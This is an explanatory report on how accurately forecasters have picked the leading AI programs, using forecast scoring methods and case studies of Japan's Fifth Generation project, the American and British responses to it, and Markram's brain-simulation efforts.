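# How well forecasts pick the AI programs that go on to lead

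## What it means to pick a leader, and how to score the pick

An AI program, in this report, is an organised effort by a state, company or research group to build artificial intelligence or model the brain. It leads if it has the most capable systems at a given date, by a stated measure. Ministries and investors regularly fund programs based on judgments about which will lead, and governments sometimes speed up their own work because they believe a rival is ahead.

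Confident judgments of this kind have gone badly wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's account of the AI project that John McCarthy started at Stanford in 1963. McCarthy meant to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, an aim that Moravec called "then-plausible". According to Daniel Crevier's history of the field, such a machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier. One anecdote is little help with the main questions, which are how often people pick the program that goes on to lead and whether their picks are better than those made by a rule that takes no expertise.

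### Approach, organisation and nation

Someone who predicts a winner in AI may mean an approach, an organisation or a nation. An approach is the technical idea behind a program, such as logic programming (deduction from stated facts and rules), brain simulation, or neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections.

In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared three approaches to AI: logical, heuristic (rule-of-thumb) and neurological. Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and nothing spectacular from neurological work in the next decade or two unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. This judgment was about right for the period Shannon chose. By the early 1980s companies were profiting from expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems,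 and funding for neural-network research had largely dried up years before. The forecast looks like a miss if it is scored against today's leading systems, which are built on neural networks, though Shannon also saw a long-range future for neurological work.

Predicting which organisation will lead is a different question from predicting which nation will, though people often confuse the two. When the United States set up a research consortium in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, the worry was about national competitiveness, regardless of which firm or technique might provide it.

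A forecast can be right at one level and wrong at another, as an invented case shows. In 2005 a science ministry gives neural networks a 60% chance of leading by 2025, a bold view for the time. It funds North, the laboratory with the strongest neural-network group, and gives it a 30% chance of leading if neural networks do. North has no chance of leading with any other approach, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Even strong confidence in an approach justifies only a modest probability for any one laboratory. In 2025 neural networks lead, but the best system belongs to a company that opened in another country in 2015. The ministry picked the right approach but the wrong organisation, and also the wrong nation if it was counting on North to put its own country ahead.

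A forecast of who will lead later differs from an assessment of who leads now, because better measurement can correct an assessment today, but a forecast can't be checked until its date. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, an early 2026 blog post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, contains both. It ranks five companies on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research, mostly as things stood at the time. Google has the best average rank, 2.0 against 2.6 for Anthropic, but the post gives extra weight to talent and research automation and so picks Anthropic to lead at the end of the year. A reader who accepted all the rankings but weighted them differently could pick Google.

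### What a fair test needs

That post has a dated statement and a named program, two of the things a fair test needs, but it lacks a measure of success that both sides accept beforehand. The forecast is about the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed", so two honest graders could disagree in December about whether it came true.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will China lead in AI?" would fail because "lead" is undefined. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made a narrower forecast in 2025, that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The 2026 report graded this a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first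 place in July on the web-development board of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's choices between paired answers. The report added that this was "not overall or sustained model supremacy", so the forecast would have been a miss if it had required an overall lead.

Listing the candidates is also hard. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Sempere points out that a list of today's leading labs may omit important Chinese ones or a newcomer that later displaces the rest. Sempere proposes counting a lab as leading if, in the past two years, it has done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. This definition is deliberately broad, and it depends on good records of training runs. A simpler precaution is to include "some other organisation" among the answers and give it a probability.

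Even a well-designed forecasting survey may not test whether people can pick the leader. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast a list of quantities a year ahead. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers fixed the questions in advance, so nobody could change them to suit the results. But the best score could come from any lab, and people could forecast the three companies' total revenue without knowing which would grow fastest.

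Finally, a forecast's picks must be compared with those of a simple rule. Weather forecasters use *skill* to mean accuracy beyond that of a reference forecast. The World Meteorological Organization's verification group lists chance, persistence (no change) and climatology (the long-run frequency) as the usual references. For AI programs, persistence means predicting that today's leader will stay ahead.

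Experts often lose to rules like that. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) describes a study in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a formula that predicted more of the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On the 38 questions with known answers, individuals failed to beat either a no-change rule or an extrapolation of the trend. The median forecast of the whole group did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend.

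The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. A person who always says 0% will usually have a better record than one who says 2% for decades, until the catastrophe happens. In the same 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Only the record can settle whether the leader changes slowly or quickly.

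### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A *base rate* is how often a kind of outcome happens, and it is a natural starting point for a forecast. In Sempere's example, someone thinking of founding a startup could look at the success rate of all new businesses, of startups, or of startups founded by friends. These rates differ, and choosing between them takes judgment. For AI programs, one candidate is the share of one year's leaders that still lead the next year.

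Yearly risks also add up faster than people tend to expect. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A leader with a 20% risk of losing first place in any year has a 67% chance of losing it at least once in five years. The chance that another program leads at the end of those five years is lower, because the original leader might win first place back. Still, "today's leader stays ahead" is a much stronger claim over five years than over one.

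*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. An early set of 85 rain forecasts was poorly calibrated. Brier (1950) reported in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Weather forecasters have since become one of the best-calibrated professions studied, according to Gardner and Tetlock.

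Calibration is only part of accuracy. A person who always gives the base rate will be well calibrated but will never tell one lab from another. Current AI forecasters can also have similar overall accuracy but different calibration. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came within a point of each other on overall accuracy, but the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.110 for Claude and 0.058 for GPT.

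The *Brier score* covers both aspects. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, added up the squares over all possible outcomes, so his original score ran from 0 to 2. The version defined here, which runs from 0 to 1, is now also common. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a contest of more than 200 questions that US intelligence agencies ran and decided by Brier score.

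The main advantage of the Brier score, where lower is better, is that exaggerating a forecast worsens the forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*.

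A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives about 0.12 for the general public and 0.10 for superforecasters on one standard set of questions. These scores can be compared only with others on the same questions, because anyone can score well on a set of improbable events by saying "no" to all of them.

Now take four invented labs. A forecaster gives A, the present leader, a 50% chance of leading in a year's time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. A second person gives each lab 25%, and a third is certain of A. If B leads, the forecaster's score is (0.5² + 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.05²) / 4, or 0.191. The other possibilities work the same way:

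| Lab that leads | Forecaster | Equal odds | Certain of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.091 | 0.188 | 0 |
| B | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.266 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.316 | 0.188 | 0.5 |

The forecast scores better than equal odds only if A wins. If B wins, it scores slightly worse, even though it rated B above 25%, because it gave A half the probability. If the forecast's probabilities are correct, its average score over many such questions will be 0.159, compared with 0.188 for equal odds and 0.25 for giving A 100%. Giving the incumbent 100% beats equal odds only where incumbents keep the lead more than 62.5% of the time.

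A single outcome is weak evidence of who has skill. With these numbers, the forecaster would need to answer about 27 independent questions for their expected advantage over equal odds to reach two standard errors, a usual threshold for ruling out luck. At one question a year, that would take about 27 years, longer than most forecasting careers. Tests of leadership picks therefore have to pool many forecasters, shorter periods or several measures, but the pooled questions are seldom independent.

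### Two traps in looking back

Most evidence about past picks comes from people who already know what happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Some students were told no ending. Others were told that a particular one had occurred, which in most groups was false. The students were then asked how likely a British victory had been, based on the account. Those told no ending said 33.8% on average, and those told the British had won said 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending rated it as more likely than students who were told none, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In further experiments, people overestimated what they would have known without the answer.

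The original experiments have a weaker replication record than their fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis, and it is clearly a risk for histories of AI. Muehlhauser found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI methods of the day largely correct, but conceded that nobody can now read it without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

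Selection bias is a separate problem, because people remember famous failures and surprise winners and forget the rest. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of one collection of 65 AI forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists, and the subjects of one interview series. Some of the famous failures are also doubtful evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

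Surprise winners mislead in the other direction, because a forecaster who picked one by luck can look skilled. If 64 analysts each choose one of four labs at random, three years running, on average one of them will be right all three years. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct call on an extreme success can even be a sign of poor judgment. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme event when one happens. The remedy is to score all of a forecaster's predictions, including the misses.

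### Aims other than leading

A program can fall behind, or never compete, and still do what its funders wanted. Europe's Human Brain Project had aims in neuroscience that a ranking of AI systems would not measure. FutureSearch's author ranked the companies without considering their business objectives, although a company may care more about revenue than about having the best model. Expert systems are perhaps the clearest case. They did not lead to general machine intelligence, but by 1986 one of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring customers' orders.

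## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programs it provoked

In October 1981, when companies were just beginning to profit from expert systems, the Japanese government announced a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer. The following April, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) opened a laboratory for the work in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Many people abroad took the plan as a sign that Japan would soon lead the world in computing, and by the end of 1983 American and British programs had begun, partly in response. The episode is a good test because the forecasts were published and dated, and the project had numerical targets.

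### The machine and the case for it

According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, the purpose was to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing, using logic programming. A logic program consists of facts and rules. Suppose a computer has the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and that Japan is in Asia, and a rule that X is in Z if X is in Y and Y is in Z. To find out whether Kyoto is in Asia, the computer looks for a rule whose conclusion fits the question, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions from facts or further rules. One such step is a logical inference, which by the planners' figures is equivalent to between 100 and 1,000 ordinary instructions. A large question branches into many smaller ones, and different processors can work on different branches at the same time. Most computers of the day carried out one instruction after another, so a machine with a thousand processors,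 built for logic, might be much faster.

*Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a schedule with three stages. ICOT would study existing methods and build prototypes, then build small parallel systems from 1985, and finish a full-scale machine by 1991. The machine's software would converse in ordinary language and let people without training write programs. Prolog, the main logic-programming language, suited a single processor, so the researchers developed a related language for parallel machines. Once a rule's test succeeds, a program in the new language uses that rule and never goes back to try the others. This made parallel work manageable but lost some of Prolog's automatic searching.

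Even after the project ended, Philip Treleaven of University College London thought logic programming had been a sensible bet in 1982. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Treleaven, 1992), he wrote that the planners had no alternative to logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". That is a little too generous, because American AI researchers already had another language, LISP, with far more users. But logic programming was a respectable choice, and expert systems had shown that rules could be worth money.

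There was also an economic argument, which Brian Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada, laid out in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984). He reasoned that chip factories would soon make more chips than professional users could absorb, and that only consumers could take up the surplus. He expected that consumers would not learn to program, so they would need machines that understood speech and pictures and held expert knowledge. The Japanese planners' list of projects roughly matched these needs.

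The project's cost was modest for its aim. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts it at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the core staff at around 100 young engineers. The government paid the full cost. According to Cusumano, MITI had proposed a budget about twice as large, expecting companies to contribute, but they declined.

### What people predicted

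The best-known forecast came from Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led one of the groups that pioneered expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Their book on the project appeared in 1983, and a magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), contains its main claims. They wrote that the United States had pioneered the technology and had been "preeminent in information technology for decades", but they forecast that Japan would gain an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the middle of the 1990s. They thought even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business.

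Much of their argument concerned Japanese society. They cited high newspaper circulation, good schools, a national policy that anticipated the future, and the personality of ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, who demanded that his engineers cut a two-year hardware schedule to eighteen months. When they visited in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and some terminals. They also reported that a minority of the staff came from firms that expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had sent people only under pressure from MITI.

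Feigenbaum had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, as Phillips (1999) notes in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI businesses of the 1980s. Phillips thought Feigenbaum's book aimed to scare its readers into action. American funding for AI would have been good for Feigenbaum's companies whether or not Japan succeeded, though that does not show that his forecast was insincere.

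John McCarthy, whose own ten-year attempt to build an intelligent machine had failed, wrote a *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* for the magazine Reason in 1983. He had little doubt that ICOT could build parallel machines for logic programs, which he called a "straightforward engineering task". But he thought the project's larger aim depended on giving computers common sense, his own field, and that this would take scientific discoveries nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He also doubted that engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were the right people to work on it.

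McCarthy also objected to the "apocalyptic language" Western computer scientists were using to urge on their governments, as if only one country's computer industry could survive. He was gentler with the book itself, which he thought was properly cautious about the form an American project should take. He agreed that such a project could not resemble the Apollo moon program, whose managers could plan to the end because they needed no new science.

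A Canadian government paper, *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), took the opposite view. It described building such machines as mostly a matter of systems integration, or combining results from several established fields. Gaines largely agreed. He went through the objectives in detail and found all of them "eminently reasonable" and consistent with the state of the art. But he found no clear idea of what people would use the machines for, a question he thought everyone was neglecting in the excitement.

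A committee on supercomputers convened by the White House science office met on 24 January 1983. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo written two days later, records that opinions "differed dramatically". According to the memo, there appeared to be no strong commitment at that point to a government response. The science office gave committee members two weeks to answer a list of questions, including how likely the Japanese were to succeed and on what evidence. CIA analysts wrote a reply, but when the agency released the papers in 2010, it withheld the 26 pages that followed the covering note.

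The questions treated the Fifth Generation and Japan's supercomputer effort almost as one subject, which Gaines warned against. MITI was funding a separate eight-year project to build a very fast numerical computer, which directly threatened American makers such as Cray. Press reports often treated the two projects as one. Readers who did the same would have thought the Fifth Generation more practical and more threatening than it was.

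Japanese computer companies were in the best position to judge the project, and they gave it lukewarm support. Eight of them sent researchers at the government's expense. Creative Computing (1984) reported that many people had at first seen the project as too idealistic, but that it had since captured the imagination of the industry. Even so, the companies did not help fund it. According to Cusumano, only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, seemed to show much enthusiasm. But the companies had reason to refuse funding even if they expected the project to succeed. ICOT did most of its research in a common laboratory with strict shared targets, so a company could not easily steer the money towards its own products or get ahead of the others with the results.

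Outsiders also used the wrong base rate. They pointed to Japan's success in cars and semiconductors, and MITI had indeed sponsored a useful joint semiconductor project in the late 1970s. But the Fifth Generation was largely a software project, so Japan's earlier government-backed software projects were a more relevant sample, though a small one. Cusumano lists five that began between 1966 and 1976. Two failed completely, one produced 70 programs that hardly anyone used, and another produced about 20 separate tools instead of the promised automated software factory. Only the fifth, on recognising characters and images, led to several commercial products.

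### The money it moved abroad

The largest American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. The initiative spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. DARPA's managers wanted computers that would run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like a person. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes the three applications chosen to interest the armed services: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders run a battle.

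Robert Kahn, who first conceived the program, pictured it as a pyramid. Its layers, from bottom to top, were better facilities for making chips, microelectronics, new computer designs, AI software, and machine intelligence. Advances in each layer would support the one above. Kahn and his colleagues thought the technologies were ready and only needed to be connected. Their plan was close to the kind McCarthy had warned against in 1983, because it assumed that the discoveries needed at the top would arrive on time.

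Roland and Shiman conclude that the American program "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", although they credit it with remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weaker parts and renamed the effort "high performance computing". Most veterans of the program believed it had made a historic contribution, but a 2004 review of Roland and Shiman's history, Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, said that most people considered it a failure. Cusumano compared the two programs in 1989 and found that the Americans were slower than ICOT to meet their research targets, except in parallel computer design.

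The other American response came from private companies. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, began work in 1983 under Admiral Bobby Inman. McCarthy's review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book already mentions MCC, so the consortium was a reaction to the Japanese announcement and not to the book. By 1989 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $70 million a year, according to Cusumano. Six years at that rate would have cost as much as the whole Japanese project. Its members, which included Boeing, Motorola and Digital Equipment Corporation, wanted better software tools, chip packaging, chip design systems and advanced computers. AI was one part of the work on advanced computers.

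McCarthy welcomed MCC because industry was paying for basic research without a government plan. But MCC's members disagreed about the agenda and paid for different projects, and each had rights only to the results of work it funded. They did not always send their best people. In 1988 only about 30% of the researchers came from member companies, and the rest had to keep selling their work to the shareholders.

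In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, MCC's most ambitious AI project, a ten-year effort to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical form that a computer could reason with. Nobody at ICOT was working on this problem. Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked facts so obvious that no expert would mention them. He expected a program with enough of these facts to learn more by reading. Cyc continued after MCC closed, as a separate company called Cycorp, and found some customers. But it did not become the general foundation for intelligent software that Lenat had wanted, and today's leading systems learn from data instead.

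Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year plan costing about £350 million, of which the government paid somewhat more than half. It covered expert systems, chips, software engineering and speech. Its aims were modelled on those of the Fifth Generation, but it had no central laboratory, and its 2,000 researchers worked on some 200 separate projects in universities and companies. A 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill had criticised British AI so strongly that the research council cut the field's funding, and Phillips dates the recovery to Alvey. She adds that few of the results reached the market through new companies, which she attributes to a business climate less favourable to startups than the American one. The European Community's equivalent, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and spent $1.5 billion on more than 200 projects.

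Besides fear of Japan, Roland and Shiman give several reasons for Strategic Computing, including better chips, the Reagan administration's military build-up, and the Falklands War, which had shown what "smart" weapons could do. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, linked Kahn's technical vision to worries in Congress about Japan. The Japanese project probably made the program easier to sell, but Roland and Shiman do not suggest that DARPA would otherwise have done nothing. Gaines noticed the same effect in 1984. He wrote that Japan's reputation was "legitimating much related research in the West", and many computer scientists clearly welcomed the resulting prestige and funding.

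### What ICOT delivered

Charts attached to the 1983 intelligence memo reproduce many of the original targets, so the results can be set beside them.

| Original target | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | 150 million |
| 1,000 processors working in parallel | 64 by 1989, about 1,000 at the end |
| Expert advisers with 10,000 or more rules, used through speech and ordinary language | Applications built as demonstrations only |
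| Translation at 90% accuracy for 30% or less of the human cost | No deployed system |

The engineering went well, as McCarthy had expected. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe reviewed the work and called the language system for parallel machines excellent. The machine speed they reported was about 5,000 times what ICOT had planned for its first machine, due in December 1983. ICOT's researchers also showed that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to achieve when nobody can predict how a search will branch. In *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), Uchida thought this was probably a world first for major AI applications. One of ICOT's theorem-proving programs later settled some open questions in algebra.

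Judgments made midway through the project were a poor guide to this part of the outcome. When ICOT showed its machine in the United States in October 1989, the editor of a newsletter on Japanese technology called the drop from 1,000 processors to 64 "quite a step down". *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) also quoted Ewing Lusk, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, who said that the project was "pretty much on track" and that the machine was only one stage. Lusk was right about the hardware, but the machine could not talk, and Fuchi said that the main goal was now parallel processing, not understanding language.

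The project's main disappointment was its applications. Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported that ICOT produced no stream of programs that computer customers found useful, and that this and the reliance on Prolog disenchanted the manufacturers. A high-level committee set up by MITI rated the results highly as academic work but found them too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. In June 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone. In a New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Fuchi said that critics had called the project too reckless at the start, and that people in Japan and abroad now faulted it for missing its "grand goals".

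The foreign researchers who wrote final evaluations for ICOT that month were kinder. Treleaven called the project a "major success", mainly for its effect on software research in Japan and on how governments organise joint research. He considered the plan and the national consensus behind it the most valuable part. Ehud Shapiro, who worked on parallel logic languages, wrote that ICOT had reached its technological goals and raised Japan's standing. But Shapiro (1992) conceded that the applications had shown the approach to be practical without showing its "conclusive superiority". He thought ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, away from the people who might need them.

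These evaluators were hardly neutral. Shapiro said he had believed in the project's direction, and Evan Tick, another evaluator, had worked at ICOT on an American grant. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) is still a useful summary of opinion. He wrote that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. The defenders' claim about training has firmer support. About 30 of the project's researchers moved to major Japanese universities between 1991 and 1993, and by late 1994 more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's software. These numbers are respectable for a research project but very small for a technology that was supposed to take over computing.

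### Why it did not bring Japan the lead

Critics have most often blamed the approach. Cusumano wrote that ICOT bet "perhaps too heavily on a narrow aspect" of AI, and a panel of American experts had worried about this in 1987. The panel praised the software engineering as superb and thought Japanese work on speech, images, translation and expert systems was at least equal to American work. It noted that ICOT was not pursuing LISP or neural networks, although Japanese companies were studying them in their laboratories. ICOT's choice of logic programming put off customers because few programmers knew Prolog.

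It does not explain why ICOT failed to produce a machine that could converse and reason like a person. Strategic Computing spread its money over vision, speech, expert systems and several computer designs, and it also failed to produce one. So did Cyc, whose whole purpose was to solve the common-sense problem. No program of the 1980s had an approach that could have produced such a machine in ten years with the computers then available.

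The hardware bet better explains the commercial failure. All of ICOT's major software ran only on its own special machines, which almost nobody outside the project owned. After the main project ended, a smaller team spent two years adapting the software to ordinary computers. By then, according to Uchida, one standard DEC workstation could perform 3.7 million inferences a second. ICOT's parallel machine could perform 150 million, equal to about 40 of these workstations, ignoring the time they would lose exchanging data and assuming the two measurements are comparable.

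Readers of Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have foreseen this. They wrote that information technology doubled in power every two years on average, which comes to a factor of 32 over a decade. A special-purpose computer has to beat the ordinary computers available when it is ready, and makers of ordinary computers can spread the cost of each improvement over far more sales. The American firms that built LISP machines had the same problem. Phillips lists the falling cost of standard chips and the rise of the personal computer among the reasons they struggled.

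A third explanation, that ICOT never promised what people later blamed it for missing, is only partly right. McCarthy noted in 1983 that the project's central term, "knowledge information processing", didn't specify a level of performance, and foreign accounts exaggerated. The Los Angeles Times was still calling the project a "multibillion-dollar effort", comparable to the moon landing, when the true cost was under half a billion. But the exaggeration began in Japan. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired ICOT's main committee, had written in 1982 that in the new systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". The targets for speech and translation were also set in Japan, and Treleaven, who defended the project, accepted that the estimates for speech had been too ambitious.

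### Whose judgments held up

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right about who led in 1983 and wrong about who would lead in the mid-1990s. Their worst forecast was that even partial success would put Japan far ahead. The project partly succeeded, but Japan did not gain that lead. They would have forecast better by assuming that whoever they thought led in 1983 would still lead a decade later. They could still point to one Japanese success. In 1992 Feigenbaum led an American panel that visited 19 Japanese sites for *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, 1993), and Stanford University News Service later reported his view that Japanese companies had mastered the use of expert systems. But this was skill in applying existing technology in industry, and he and McCorduck had forecast an advantage over the rest of the world.

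Gaines accepted the technical objectives too readily, including those for speech and language, but he identified the lack of applications eight years before the final reviews. The Japanese companies that refused to pay were right about the market, although they had reasons to refuse that didn't depend on their view of the technology.

McCarthy's forecast was the best of those on record. In 1983 he predicted that the parallel machines would succeed and that the project would not reach common sense in time. He asked which parts of the plan needed only known methods and which needed discoveries, then checked whether anyone was working on the discoveries. This took expert knowledge of the field, but no view about Japan's schools or national will. With this method he could predict only which program would fall short. He did not say which approach would do better, and MCC, the one organisation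 he singled out for praise, never led in AI.

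## Programs to simulate or map the brain

The planners of the Fifth Generation tried to get intelligence from logic. Other researchers looked to the brain, then the only known example of general intelligence. One approach, whole brain emulation, is to reproduce an entire brain on a computer in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Some AI researchers surveyed in the early 2010s named it as a route to human-level AI. The other approach is to work out what particular circuits in the brain compute, then write programs that use the same methods without simulating the biology.

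*A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) calls a program an emulation if it recreates the brain's internal structure to produce its behaviour, and a simulation if it only matches the behaviour. By this definition, the large language models behind today's chatbots are simulations. Most writers use the terms less strictly. Europe's Human Brain Project, the best-known attempt at emulation, usually described its work as simulation.

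In February 2012 the journal Nature printed two short essays on whether AI should copy the brain. The one by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, was headed "Avoid the cerebral blind alley". In the other, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms, although brain scanners and other new tools now let them look inside it. Hassabis wanted AI to use the brain's methods, whereas Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wanted to simulate the whole brain.

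### Markram's forecast

In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a TED talk in Oxford, Markram (2009) said his mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. The Atlantic revisited the forecast ten years later in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) and found that he had not succeeded.

Henry Markram already had a prototype in the Blue Brain Project, which he had started at EPFL in 2005 to model a column of rat cortex about half a millimetre wide on an IBM supercomputer. His team measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of individual neurons, sorted them into types, and worked out the mix of types in each layer of the cortex. They then built a virtual column with the same mix. In 2008 they gave a column of about 10,000 virtual neurons a simulated electric shock. Activity spread back and forth between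 the layers, as it does in slices of living brain, although nobody had programmed it to.

The weak point was that nobody had a map of the connections in any mammal's cortex. Markram (2012) agreed with his critics that it was impossible to measure the human brain's 100 trillion connections. He planned instead to find the rules by which a brain grows and have a computer apply them. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote that Blue Brain's rule was to make a connection with some probability wherever the branches of two model neurons touched. He pointed out that researchers had already found real circuits that broke this rule.

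Markram's 2012 article included a chart with dates, so it is possible to score it.

| Date | Milestone on the chart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | One column of rat cortex, 10,000 neurons | Done |
| 2011 | 100 columns | Done, by Markram's account |
| 2014 | Complete rodent brain | About 30,000 rat neurons released in 2015, and 4.2 million later |
| 2023 | Complete human brain | Not done |

Even the 4.2 million neurons are only about 2% of a rat's brain, by Markram's count of 200 million. The model had grown a hundredfold between 2008 and 2011, and the chart projected the same growth again by 2014. But the earlier growth came from joining columns of similar tissue, and to finish a rat's brain, somebody would have to measure all the other regions.

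Markram was closer to right about computers. He thought a cell-by-cell model of the human brain would need a computer that runs at one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second, and that such computers would exist by about 2020. Schons says a digital neuron usually needs 1 to 10 million operations a second. The 86 billion neurons in a human brain would then need 0.09 to 0.86 exaflops, so Markram's estimate was reasonable. The computers came a few years later than he hoped, and Europe's first was due in 2024.

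Brain simulation projects never had a clear definition of success. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain, and Markram wrote to the company calling it a "scam" because Modha's neurons were much simpler than real ones. Seung thought the complaint also applied to Markram, whose own project had no agreed test either. A team led by Jianfeng Feng of Fudan University has since run a model with 86 billion neurons, guided by scans of Feng's own brain. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours on 14,012 graphics processors, and the predicted scans correlated only moderately with the real ones. The model counts as a simulated human brain if it only needs the right number of neurons, but not if it has to meet the standard of realism Markram applied to the cat simulation.

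### Selection, revolt and a change of aim

Markram's plan was well timed, because in 2009 the European Commission began preparing a competition for "flagship" technology projects of about €1 billion each, which were supposed to "enable Europe to take the lead". Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* attributes the scheme to fear of falling further behind the United States in computing. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said that "politicians wanted to do something for European industry to catch up". Japan's reputation had influenced the American and British governments in a similar way in 1983.

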